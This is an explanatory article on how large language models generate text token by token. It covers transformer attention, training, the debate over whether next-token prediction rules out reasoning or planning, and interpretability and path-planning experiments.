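# Do large language models only predict the next token? Planning, reasoning tokens and learning without retraining

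## What happens when a language model predicts the next token?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on such models. To produce an answer, software picks one of the candidates, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the answer is complete. Many people conclude from this procedure that a language model cannot plan a sentence, reason through a problem or learn anything after training, while others see no such limits in it. Who is right depends a good deal on what happens inside a single step and how much information carries over to the next.

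### One prompt through the network

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives the examples of "apple", which is one token, and "unbelievable", which splits into "un", "believ" and "able". A program called the tokenizer splits the text. Its vocabulary, the full list of possible tokens, is set before the model's training begins and does not change afterwards.

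A person who reads the prompt "In Tokyo the coffee cost 500" expects the next word to be "yen" because of the word "Tokyo". If the tokenizer splits the prompt into six tokens, one for each word and one for the number, "Tokyo" is five places before the token to be predicted. A predictor that looked only at the last token, "500", would therefore have little evidence for "yen".

Nearly all current assistants run on a transformer, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer first replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) learned in training for that vocabulary entry. In the 2017 model, each list had 512 numbers. The original design also adds numbers that encode each token's position, because the later operations would otherwise have no information about word order. A stack of layers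 then revises the resulting vectors, one for each position. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part.

Attention moves information between positions. At every position it computes three further vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update the position of "500", the layer compares the query there with the keys at all positions up to and including its own, and turns the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to one (the function that does this is the softmax). The output is the average of the values under those weights:

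output at position i = Σ aᵢⱼ vⱼ over all j ≤ i, where aᵢⱼ = softmax of (qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

The variable d is the number of entries in each key vector. If "Tokyo" gets a weight of 0.7, most of what arrives at "500" comes from "Tokyo". The condition j ≤ i means that a position can receive information only from itself and earlier positions. Each layer runs several of these attention heads in parallel, eight in the 2017 model, so one head could fetch the city while another fetches the fact that the sentence is about a price.

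The feed-forward part works on each position separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes one interpretation, in which the layer's first matrix detects patterns and its second supplies what to add to the vector when a pattern is present. In the example, a feed-forward layer might find "Tokyo" and "price" together in the vector at "500" and add something like "Japanese currency". Attention "primarily" routes information and feed-forward layers "often" retrieve facts, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, so this division of labour is only a tendency. Both parts add their output to the existing vector rather than replacing it, so a result from an early layer stays available to later layers unless something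 cancels it.

After the last layer, the network multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix. This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns the scores into probabilities, for example 0.9 for "yen" and the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. One run from tokens to probabilities is called a forward pass. The temporary vectors computed along the way are called activations, and the numbers in the matrices, which training has fixed, are called weights.

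### The loop and what it carries forward

The forward pass produces a probability for each possible next token, and a decoding rule outside the network picks one. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) lists the common rules. Greedy selection always takes the most likely token. Temperature sampling sharpens or flattens the probabilities before a random draw, and top-p sampling draws only from the most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a set threshold. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers even though the network computes the same probabilities for the first token each time.

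Suppose the rule picks "yen". In a process called autoregressive generation, the software appends it to the text, which now has seven tokens, and the next forward pass gives probabilities for the eighth.

In practice, each pass uses stored results from earlier passes as well as the words so far. Attention at the new position needs the keys and values of every earlier position, and because an earlier position never reads a later one, those numbers stay the same as the text grows. Implementations therefore store them in a KV cache (for keys and values) and reuse them, as *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) explains. After processing the prompt, the model computes one new position at each step and reads all the stored ones. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) puts the cache of Llama-3-70B, a model from Meta with 70 billion weights, at 0.33 megabytes per token, whereas the token's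 own number in the vocabulary fits into three bytes.

However, the cache only saves the network from repeating work. If someone deleted it and ran the same tokens through the same weights, they would get the same numbers, apart from rounding differences, so the cache adds no information beyond what the text and weights already determine. It does store intermediate results. If the network has computed at "500" that a Japanese currency comes next, or which word will end the sentence, computations at later positions can use that result even though no word in the text expresses it.

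Information also moves only upward through the layers. Attention in each layer reads the states that the layer below produced at the current and all preceding positions, which *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal property of the architecture. A result that emerges only in the top layers at one position can therefore reach the bottom layers at the next position only through the chosen token, which is fed back in as input.

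### From single tokens to whole texts

A model that gives probabilities for one token at a time still fixes a probability for every possible text. The link is the chain rule of probability:

P(r₁, …, rₙ) = ∏ P(rᵢ | r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given", and the product runs over all tokens from the first to the last. Every factor also depends on the prompt, though the formula leaves it out. Suppose the prompt is "The coffee cost" and the continuation has three tokens: "500", "yen" and a full stop. The model gives a probability of 0.2 to "500", 0.9 to "yen" after "500", and 0.5 to the full stop after "500 yen". The probability of the whole continuation is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.09. In a thousand runs with plain random sampling, about 200 would begin with "500", about 180 of those would continue with "yen", and about 90 of those would then add the full stop.

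The most likely next token doesn't always begin the most likely text. In the same example, suppose "about" has a probability of 0.3 after "The coffee cost", and no single token after "about" has a probability above 0.2. Greedy selection picks "about", so its two-token continuation has a probability of at most 0.06, while "500 yen" has a probability of 0.18.

The chain rule also works in reverse, so any distribution over texts can be split into next-token probabilities, even if the texts took a lot of foresight to write. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) therefore treats repeated next-token prediction as statistically equivalent to generating the full document. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) call the chain rule "arguably the most tempting defense" of the method. They are right to be wary of it, because the rule establishes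 what a next-token predictor could express but does not establish whether a network of practical size can compute the right probabilities or whether training will find them.

Training works on the same factors. For each text in a very large collection, the network gives a probability to every token that actually comes next, and the loss is the sum of the negative logarithms:

loss = −Σ log P(rᵢ | r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

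With the three probabilities above and natural logarithms, this comes to 1.61 + 0.11 + 0.69 = 2.41, which is also the negative logarithm of 0.09. Lowering the loss is therefore the same as raising the probability of the whole text. Gradient training calculates which direction to nudge each weight to reduce the loss, makes those small changes, and repeats the process over the collection.

During training, the network always receives the true earlier tokens. If it gives "400" the highest probability after "The coffee cost" but the training text continues with "500", it next predicts what follows "500". This method, called teacher forcing, is efficient because the whole text is available from the start, so one forward pass can score every position at once. During generation there is no true text, and the model has to continue from its own output. Bachmann and Nagarajan insist on distinguishing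 training from generation because each can fail in its own way. A model may predict well after correct text but badly after its own mistakes, or teacher forcing may fail to produce an accurate predictor in the first place.

Training tunes the computation at each position to help predict later tokens as well as the next one. The loss measures the error at each token separately, but later positions read the activations at earlier ones, so the error at a later token also leads to corrections in how the network computes those earlier activations.

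### Three meanings of one phrase

"Next-token prediction" can refer to the form of a model's output, its training objective, or the computation inside it. People often switch between these meanings when they argue about language models.

The phrase correctly describes a language model's output. It also describes pretraining, the long initial phase of training on a large collection of text, but not the training that follows. Lin points out that developers then adjust the same weights with curated examples of instructions and responses, and with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that human raters prefer.

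We can learn almost nothing about a model's internal computation from the phrase "predicts the next token". Two programs can both predict the next token after "417 + 386 =" by giving probabilities for the next digit, but calculate those probabilities differently. A crude program counts which digits tend to follow an equals sign. A better one adds the numbers before it prints anything, because the leading 8 of 803 depends on carries from the digits to the right, and then gives "8" nearly all the probability.

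In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, the philosophers Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) object to the word "just". They quote the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who calls next-token prediction "an engineering fact" about these models and finds it noteworthy that it is enough for reasoning problems the model has not seen before. They reply by comparing a model for questions about baseball with a model for baking advice. Both predict tokens, so token prediction cannot explain, they argue, why the baseball model answers questions about 1970s pitchers well and questions about whisking eggs badly. They also compare the function of language models to that of Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its maker started to refine it for play. Developers likewise refine language models for answering questions.

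The baseball case is the more useful argument. A thing's function depends partly on how people choose to talk, whereas the two models differ internally, and that difference needs an explanation. The explanation need not be reasoning or planning, since a large enough store of associations would also distinguish baseball from baking.

### Where information can sit

Whether a model can learn after training is just as easy to get confused about, because information can be held in several places and only some of them last. Lin distinguishes between what the weights encode, what the current input contains, and what a product stores outside the model. Activations should have a separate row because they hold the intermediate results.

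| Place | What it holds | How long it lasts | Does gradient training change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A compressed and lossy residue of the training data | Until someone trains the model again | Yes |
| Activations | Intermediate results for the current text | As long as the software keeps the cache | Only indirectly: new weights produce new activations |
| Context | The prompt, the conversation so far, any documents that software has inserted | As long as it fits into the context window, the maximum length of input | No |
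| Outside store | Files, databases, user profiles, saved notes | Until someone deletes it | No |

If a company's staff handbook was not in the training data and is only kept in an outside store, it has no effect on the model. Once software copies a passage into the context, the model can use it through attention like any other text, and can often answer questions about it. This is called in-context learning, and it leaves the weights unchanged. Getting the handbook into the weights requires further gradient training on it, called fine-tuning. When a chat assistant greets a user by mentioning last week's project, it is normally because a program has put a saved note back into the context, not because the model's weights have changed.

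### Finding out what activations do

The claim that a model plans is a claim about its activations, and researchers have two main tools for testing such claims. One is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from activations. For the Tokyo example, a researcher would collect the activations at the last position for thousands of sentences about prices in different cities, label each with its country, and train the classifier to predict the country. If it succeeds on new sentences, the information is present at that position, but the model may not use it. As Belinkov (2021) stresses in *Probing Classifiers*, the researcher trains the probe separately, and the model's own predictions play no part in the probe's score. Barez and colleagues give several ways in which a successful probe can mislead. The information may be left over from earlier processing and not used by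 any later layer. The probe may have learned some other property that correlates with the country, and a sufficiently powerful probe can even fit noise.

In a causal intervention, researchers change an activation during the forward pass and check whether the output changes. In activation patching, they run the network on "In London the coffee cost 500", copy the part of the activations that carries the country, and paste it into the run on the Tokyo prompt. If "pounds" becomes more likely and "yen" less likely, the network uses the copied information. Another method removes the information and tests whether the network's predictions get worse. If nothing changes, that is only weak evidence that the network doesn't use the information, because, as Barez and colleagues note, a second copy or another pathway may preserve the behaviour. Positive results can also mislead, since an intervention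 can disturb more than its target.

### The questions in dispute

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, questions whether language models reason, based on how they work. He treats a model as a finite-order Markov kernel, a rule that maps a limited stretch of context to probabilities for the next token. On this view, output that looks like reasoning reflects statistical regularities and is not guaranteed to be logically consistent. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues instead that models can acquire reasoning as a behaviour, by imitating successful reasoners and then refining the process. It also argues that the older label "stochastic parrot", for a system that recombines words without understanding them, no longer fits.

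Højer's description holds for any model with fixed weights and a bounded context. It would also hold for the adding program, so we can't tell from it alone whether the rule contains steps of reasoning. His point about the missing guarantee is harder to answer, and only tests can show how often consistency fails in practice.

Experiments can address many of the remaining questions. Does a model represent a later word or idea before reaching it, and does that representation affect the words in between? Can teacher forcing teach a model to look ahead in this way, or does it reward shortcuts? When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, does the content of those tokens improve the answer, or would filler tokens help just as much? If the weights stay fixed, how much can a model learn from a private codebase or a record of its own failed attempts, and does any of that learning remain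 once the material is no longer in context?

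## Does predicting the next token rule out reasoning?

People who call a chatbot "fancy autocomplete" are comparing it with the row of suggested words above a phone keyboard. Both programs output probabilities for the next word, and nobody thinks the keyboard reasons. Researchers have published more careful versions of this argument, and most of them fit one pattern:

1. Training rewards a language model only for predicting text.
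2. A system trained in this way can learn patterns in text, but nothing beyond them.
3. Reasoning requires something beyond patterns in text.
4. Therefore a language model does not reason, even when its output looks like reasoning.

The critics disagree about what language models lack. The linguist Emily Bender argues that it is a link between words and the world, while the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati points to a procedure that runs longer on harder problems and can establish that its answer is correct.

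### Form, meaning and an octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) define form as whatever we can observe of language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is an intent that a speaker can use it to convey. Understanding an expression means working out i from e. Intents concern things outside language, like the actual window in "Open the window!". Text contains only the expressions, so Bender and Koller argue that a model trained on it can't learn which intents go with them.

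Bender and Koller illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and chat by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns to predict B's replies, then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It can keep up small talk. When A describes a catapult for coconuts, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to react to similar messages that way. Then a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never connected the word "stick" with a stick, so it can't help. Bender and Koller gave the bear question to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and its output was "You're not going to get away with this!"

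They think more text would not help the octopus, but they limit this claim to systems trained only to predict strings, which is how they define "language model". They accept that photographs, or dialogues annotated with whether the exchange succeeded, could teach a system part of the meaning relation. They also concede that a learner could conceivably pick up the meaning of a programming language from unit tests, if its developer had equipped it to interpret them. These tests pair a program with the output it should produce, and they are common in public code.

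Bender, Gebru, McMillan-Major and Mitchell coined the phrase "stochastic parrot" in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They described a language model as a system that stitches together pieces of language from its training data according to how likely the pieces are to combine, without reference to meaning. "Stochastic" means involving chance.

The octopus argument is about meaning, and some reasoning doesn't need meaning in this sense. A program that checks proofs applies rules to strings of symbols. It can confirm that Rex is green if Rex is a blicket and all blickets are green, even without a definition of "blicket". An octopus could therefore learn to draw valid conclusions about coconuts without encountering one. It would still struggle to help with the bear if A and B had never telegraphed anything useful about sticks, but language models are trained on online text, which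 includes a lot of information about sticks.

Evidence also contradicts the strongest version of the claim. According to *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Bender and Koller said that no pure language model could complete "Three plus five equals". GPT-3, which OpenAI released the same year as their paper and trained only to predict the next token, could add two-digit numbers almost without error.

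### Constant time per token

In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) calls language models "n-gram models on steroids". An n-gram model predicts each token from the n − 1 tokens before it, traditionally using a table of counts, and he considers GPT-3.5 roughly a 3,001-gram model. He says language models perform approximate retrieval, meaning that they reconstruct a plausible completion word by word from patterns in their training text, without looking up any stored document exactly.

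The label "approximate retrieval" fits a language model's inputs and outputs, but it doesn't explain how the model computes one from the other. The model can't be looking up each text in a table. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a table of every possible 3,000-token sequence would need 50,000³⁰⁰⁰ rows, a number with about 14,000 digits. Nearly all of those rows would be empty, yet the model has to produce probabilities even for texts that nobody has written before.

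Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argue in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that a system that spends the same amount of time on every token cannot do principled reasoning without outside help. Their example is the yes/no question of whether a theorem follows from a set of statements in first-order logic. A systematic search will find a proof if one exists, but may run forever if none does. A language model answers as quickly as it would answer an easy question.

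The argument is correct that a single forward pass can only guess on some problems, because it has the same number of layers for every token and some problems need more steps than any fixed number. The time a pass takes grows with the length of the text, since attention has more positions to read, but not with the difficulty of the question. This limit doesn't mean that a forward pass never reasons, because many problems need only two or three steps. The logic example also sets a standard that no person or program can meet, since none can settle every question of this kind in a finite time.

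Kambhampati's argument depends heavily on the word "principled". He doesn't count a good shortcut as reasoning unless the system can also establish from first principles that its answer is correct. That definition is reasonable for planning software, where one wrong step may make a plan useless. It is stricter than what most people mean when they ask whether a chatbot can reason, and a doctor's correct diagnosis from experience would often fail to meet it.

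A model can also write down intermediate steps, and each extra token adds another forward pass. Kambhampati and Valmeekam's group anticipated this reply in a footnote, objecting that asking for step-by-step work changes the original prompt or the training. This limits their argument to direct answers, so it doesn't cover everything a model can do by running in a loop.

### What the critics say now

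Bender still argues that language models only manipulate form and imitate the way people use language, as she says in an interview, El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026). In another interview, El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), she explains that we imagine a mind behind any text because human writers have one. Salvaggio (2026) writes in *🎯🦜* that the parrot comparison has become "increasingly contested". Both Bender and Mitchell published updates on it this year.

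The role of performance in the argument has changed. In 2020 Bender and Koller predicted that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. Bender and Inie (2026) argue in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* that even flawless performance of a task we associate with intelligence doesn't make a system intelligent. In *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, Ray and Guest (2026), who defend a careful use of the parrot metaphor, similarly move the question from whether these models work to "what kind of working is happening" and at whose expense. This position is coherent, and a correct answer can come from a bad process. But if no performance could count against the position, we can no longer use it to predict what models will fail at.

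Kambhampati has revised his account more than Bender has. His early evidence included planning puzzles on which GPT-4's score collapsed when his group renamed the objects and actions. In *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025) report that newer models trained to write out intermediate steps are "a clear step up", with OpenAI's o1-preview solving about half of the renamed puzzles. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), he places these models "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, though closer to pattern matching. He also says "We are in wondrous times" about an OpenAI model that had solved a well-known open problem in mathematics. He still rejects the usual explanation of such successes, and in the position paper *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*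 (2026), his group warns against treating the text a model writes before its answer as a record of thought.

### A probability that depends on later words

The weakest point in the numbered argument is the claim that training on prediction yields only surface patterns. A small example shows why. Suppose a text reads "Her brother works with company accounts. He is", and only three continuations are possible: "an accountant" with a probability of 0.7, "an auditor" with 0.2 and "a bookkeeper" with 0.1. The next token is then either "an" or "a", and we get its probability by adding up the continuations that begin with it:

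P(an) = 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9

P(a) = 0.1

The choice between "a" and "an" depends on the sound of the next word, so the correct probability of "an" depends on a profession the text hasn't named yet. If an earlier sentence mentions that the brother left school at sixteen and records the day's sales, the three probabilities might become 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, and P(an) drops to 0.3. A predictor that ignored the brother's schooling would get P(an) wrong, even though his schooling has nothing to do with the grammar of articles. In longer texts too, the probability of the next token is the sum of the probabilities of all complete continuations that start with it. Accurate prediction can therefore require information about what comes later in the text.

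The sum alone doesn't force a model to have that information, because every next-token predictor satisfies it, including a bad one. A model might give "an" a probability of 0.5 regardless of context, then give "accountant" 0.78 and "auditor" 0.22 at the next step. The two continuations then have probabilities of 0.39 and 0.11, which add up to 0.5. Only training to match real text pushes a model to take the brother's history into account.

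Even a model with perfect probabilities may not plan. One possible mechanism represents "accountant" first and derives "an" from it. Another uses a learned association between company accounts and "an", and computes nothing about particular professions until the article has been generated. A third would look up the probability in a huge table. All three give "an" a probability of 0.9, so we can't tell them apart from the probability alone.

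### From the objective to the mechanism

Defenders of language models often compare training with evolution. Evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing arithmetic is not thinking about reproduction. By analogy, a network trained to predict the next token need not contain anything that resembles guessing from word frequencies.

Scott Alexander (2026), in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, distinguishes four levels. The first is the outer process that designs the learner, which is evolution for people and AI companies for language models. The second is the learning rule. For models this is mostly next-token prediction, and for brains, he argues, it is mostly predicting the next sensory input, a theory neuroscientists call predictive coding. The third level consists of the world models and procedures that learning has produced, and the fourth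 consists of the low-level computations that carry them out. A child learns addition partly by predicting what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but once she has learned it, she simply adds. Alexander concedes that the popular comparison between next-token prediction and reproduction is slightly off, because reproduction is the goal of the outer process, while next-token prediction is a learning rule.

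He also cites a study in which Anthropic researchers examined how Claude predicts where a line of text will break, a literal case of next-token prediction. They found that the model tracks its position in the line along a spiral in a six-dimensional space, and compares quantities by rotating such curves. This mechanism would be hard to guess from the training objective.

The analogy weakens the case for inferring a model's mechanism from its training objective, but it doesn't show which mechanism the model has. Evolution also produced simple behavior, such as moths circling a lamp until they die. If predictive coding turns out to be wrong as a theory of the brain, the parallel with brains is much weaker. The comparison also leaves out the difference that matters most to Bender and Koller, which is that a child's sensory input comes from the world, whereas a model's tokens come from people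 writing about it. Alexander mentions the difference between tokens and sense data but leaves it for another essay.

*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that predicting text well can require reasoning. Its example is an online transcript in which a student asks a physics professor a new question. There is no earlier copy of the professor's answer to imitate, so a model that can predict it must be able to reason about physics at least as well as the professor.

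The conditional is hard to fault, but training doesn't guarantee that a model will meet its condition. Suppose the professor's answer has 200 tokens, and only five of them depend on working out the physics. A model that has learned the style of physics answers but no physics might give the correct token a probability of 0.5 at 195 positions and 0.1 at the other five. Its loss is 195 × 0.69 + 5 × 2.30, or about 146, and the five physics tokens account for only 8 per cent of that. Training rewards learning physics, but a model can also reduce its loss a lot by learning vocabulary and tone. How much physics it learns depends on its size, its data and the solution gradient training happens to reach.

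Bender and Koller provide some support for the professor argument. They point out that people constantly come up with new things to talk about, so an octopus that relied on memory would need infinitely many stored replies. They conclude that the octopus will fail. Yudkowsky and Soares would conclude from the same premise that a good enough predictor must have something better than stored replies. We can decide between these conclusions only by examining trained models.

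Current assistants are also no longer trained purely to predict. After pretraining, developers adjust them with rewards for answers that people prefer or that solve a problem. A model may have learned that a swear word is the most likely ending to a dirty joke, and still give a different punchline because later training discouraged swearing. This later training takes current assistants outside Bender and Koller's definition of a language model. Its human judgements of answer quality also closely resemble the success annotations that Bender and Koller accept as a source of meaning.

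Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam object that rewarding a model for answers that a checking program accepts doesn't change how it works. The model still outputs one token after another, and only the probabilities change. Kambhampati's group describes this training as "compiling reasoning into retrieval". The method also requires a model that already produces a correct solution occasionally, since otherwise there is nothing to reward.

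Like the argument it defends, this objection infers too much from the form of the output. The model still produces one token at a time, but its changed weights may carry out a very different computation. It's also unclear how a compiled skill differs from any other skill. The 2025 article itself cites a saying, attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, that intelligence consists in making the testing of ideas part of generating them. Performance on unfamiliar problems would help show whether there is a difference. Kambhampati's group maintains that a model trained on multiplication problems of one size soon gets worse as the numbers grow longer, which shouldn't happen if the model really grasped the procedure.

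### A board the model never saw

Othello is a board game in which two players place black and white discs on 64 squares and flip each other's discs. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next move in about 20 million games, each written as a list of moves such as "E3, D3, C4". The network received no rules and no picture of a board. After training, its top prediction was illegal in about 0.01 per cent of cases. The researchers also chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data. The network did nearly as well on the removed games, so memory of whole games can't explain the result.

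To choose a legal move, a player has to know where the discs are. The researchers trained probes to read the state of each square from the network's activations. Simple linear probes misread about one square in five, but slightly more powerful probes misread only 1.7 per cent. The researchers then altered the activations until the probe read a particular disc as having the other colour, and checked which moves the network predicted. The predictions differed from the legal moves on the altered board by 0.12 moves on average, compared with 2.68 when the activations were left alone. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

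Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg explained the failure of the linear probes a year later, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). The network encodes squares mainly as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. With those labels, a linear probe reads the board almost perfectly.

So a network trained only on next-token prediction can build a model of the situation behind the tokens and use it. This is evidence against the idea that prediction yields only statistics about which tokens tend to follow which. It is weaker evidence against Bender and Koller's position, because they allow that a system might learn hidden structure such as syntax from form alone, and they could count the board as structure of that kind. Othello is also far simpler than ordinary language, because the list of moves determines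 the board exactly. And the 20 million games consisted of random legal moves, so the network learned to follow the game, but predicting the moves did not require it to learn to play well.

### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) looked for intermediate steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model. They gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". A person would first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. The model could do the same, or it could have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences.

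The researchers built a second, more readable network that approximates the first. It replaces the neurons in the feed-forward layers with 30 million "features", units that often respond to a recognisable concept such as Texas. They traced which features influenced which others on this prompt and found a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" together with "capital" to "say Austin". They also found a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin" that operates alongside the longer one.

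Since these paths belong to the approximation, the team tested them on Claude itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, activity in the "Texas" features fell and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, it completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital. They also replaced the "Texas" features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not produce that answer, so the model must use the state as an intermediate step.

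All of this happens within one forward pass, before the model has written anything. A model that spends constant time per token can therefore still perform at least two steps of inference. The number of steps is limited, because each step that builds on an earlier one needs a later layer, and the number of layers is fixed. Kambhampati could also reply that combining two remembered facts is still retrieval, and the experiment doesn't show that the model will combine them correctly for every city.

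Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are the successes. Even in those cases, they captured only a small part of what the model does. Some swaps needed a stronger intervention than others, particularly when the substitute for Texas was not a US state. They call their examples existence proofs, meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in a particular context, with no guarantee that the model uses it elsewhere.

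## Can next-token training fail to teach planning?

The Othello network tracked the board but never had to plan a game, which requires choosing early moves in light of later ones. There are two technical arguments that next-token predictors are bad at planning. They correspond to the two failures that Bachmann and Nagarajan distinguish, one in generation and one in teacher forcing, and fixing one does not fix the other.

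### Small errors in a long answer

Bachmann and Nagarajan cite a 2024 lecture by the computer scientist Yann LeCun for the argument about generation, and they trace its mathematics back to work from 2006 and 2010. Suppose a question has exactly one correct answer, n tokens long. Suppose also that after any correct beginning, the model picks a wrong next token with probability e. It then gets the first token right with probability 1 − e, the first two with probability (1 − e)², and the whole answer with probability

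P(no wrong token) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 0.01 per token, the chance of a perfect 200-token answer is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13. At 1,000 tokens, it drops to about 1 in 23,000.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes the same error rate at every token. Many tokens are easy to get right once the difficult choices have been made. If an answer involves ten difficult choices, each with a 5 per cent error rate, and every other token is nearly certain to be right, the answer will be correct about 60 per cent of the time, whether it has 200 tokens or 2,000.

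The formula also counts every departure from one particular text as an error. That makes sense for an account number, but there are thousands of good ways to explain why the sky is blue, and writing "large" where the reference answer has "big" is not a mistake.

Finally, the formula assumes that errors are never corrected. Suppose a program divides the 200 tokens into 20 steps of ten tokens each, checks every step and has the model retry any that fail, with up to three attempts per step. A single attempt succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. If the checker is perfect and the attempts are independent, all three attempts fail in fewer than one in a thousand steps, and the whole answer is right about 98 per cent of the time instead of 13 per cent. If the checker misses half of the errors, the figure is only about 36 per cent. Models that write reasoning tokens sometimes check and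 repair their own work in the text, but they also have to detect an error before they can repair it.

A model can sometimes reach its goal after a wrong turn, even without a checker. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on turn-by-turn taxi routes through Manhattan. During testing, they replaced the model's preferred turn with a random legal one 75 per cent of the time, and the model still produced a valid route on 85 per cent of trips. Because the researchers imposed only legal turns, the result doesn't show how well the model recovers from its own illegal ones.

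The compounding argument is therefore a reason to worry about long answers in which no mistake is tolerable and none can be checked for. It doesn't show that the model has failed to learn to plan, because to assume an error rate of 1 per cent per token is to assume that training has gone well. Bachmann and Nagarajan's own criticism is of that assumption.

### A path that the model can copy

Their test uses what they call a path-star graph, in which several separate paths lead away from one start node. Here is a small one with three paths:

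- 7 → 4 → 9 → 2
- 7 → 1 → 8 → 5
- 7 → 6 → 3 → 0

The model's prompt lists the nine connections in random order ("8 5", "7 4", "3 0" and so on), not laid out as paths like this, followed by the start node, 7, and the goal, 5. The model has to output "7 1 8 5". Each problem has new random labels, so the model can't memorise routes.

The easy way to solve this is to work backwards. Only one connection ends in 5, and it comes from 8. Only one ends in 8, and it comes from 1. The model could do these two lookups internally and then write the path forwards.

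Teacher forcing lets the model use another method. When the model is trained to predict 8, its input already contains the true beginning, "7 1". It can find the one connection that starts with 1 and copy the node at the other end. It can get from 8 to 5 in the same way, and neither step uses the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a show horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up involuntary cues from its trainer.

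The cheat doesn't work for the first node after the start. Three connections begin with 7, and only the goal determines which one is right. Without looking ahead, the best a model can do is give 4, 1 and 6 a probability of one third each.

The later nodes could have helped the model learn to look ahead. Predicting 8 by stepping back from the goal takes one lookup, and predicting 1 takes that lookup plus one more, so learning to predict 8 this way would be a step towards predicting 1. But once the model can copy 8 from the revealed path, its loss on that token is close to zero, and gradient training has almost nothing left to correct there. Only the loss on the first node remains, and it doesn't fall with partial progress, because a network that gets only one of the two lookups right ends up at an unrelated node and does no better than guessing.

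Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the search for the right combination of operations grows exponentially with the length of the path. With ten candidate operations for each of five lookups, there are 10⁵ (100,000) combinations, and only one lowers the loss. They concede that a network inclined to repeat the same operation at every step would have only ten candidates to try.

During generation, a model that has learned only to copy picks one of the d paths at random and follows it to the end. Its answer is right whenever the first node is right, which happens with probability 1/d.

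### What the models learned

Bachmann and Nagarajan tested a small transformer trained from scratch, the pretrained transformer GPT-2 large, and Mamba, which carries a running summary of the text forward instead of using attention. They trained each model on 200,000 graphs. With two paths of five nodes, counting the start, the three models solved between 48.5 and 49.8 per cent of new graphs. With five paths they solved about 20 per cent, and with ten paths between 8 and 10 per cent. These figures are almost exactly 1/d, where d is the number of paths, even though the test graphs had the same shape as the training graphs.

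To check that the models were copying, the researchers inserted a random first node on the same graphs and let the models continue. The models followed the path from that node in at least 95 per cent of cases, whether or not it led to the goal. Compounding errors contributed little to the failure, since the small transformer completed even 40-node paths almost without error when given the correct first node.

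Two changes to the training made the task learnable. In one, the model wrote the path backwards, from the goal to the start, so that every node followed from the one before it. In the other, called teacherless training, the researchers replaced the true earlier nodes in the input with identical dummy tokens. The model then had to predict the whole path from the list of connections, with nothing to copy. GPT-2 large solved the following percentages of new graphs:

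| Graph | Ordinary training | Path written backwards | Teacherless training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paths of 5 nodes | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 5 paths of 5 nodes | 19.4 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| 10 paths of 5 nodes | 10.3 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
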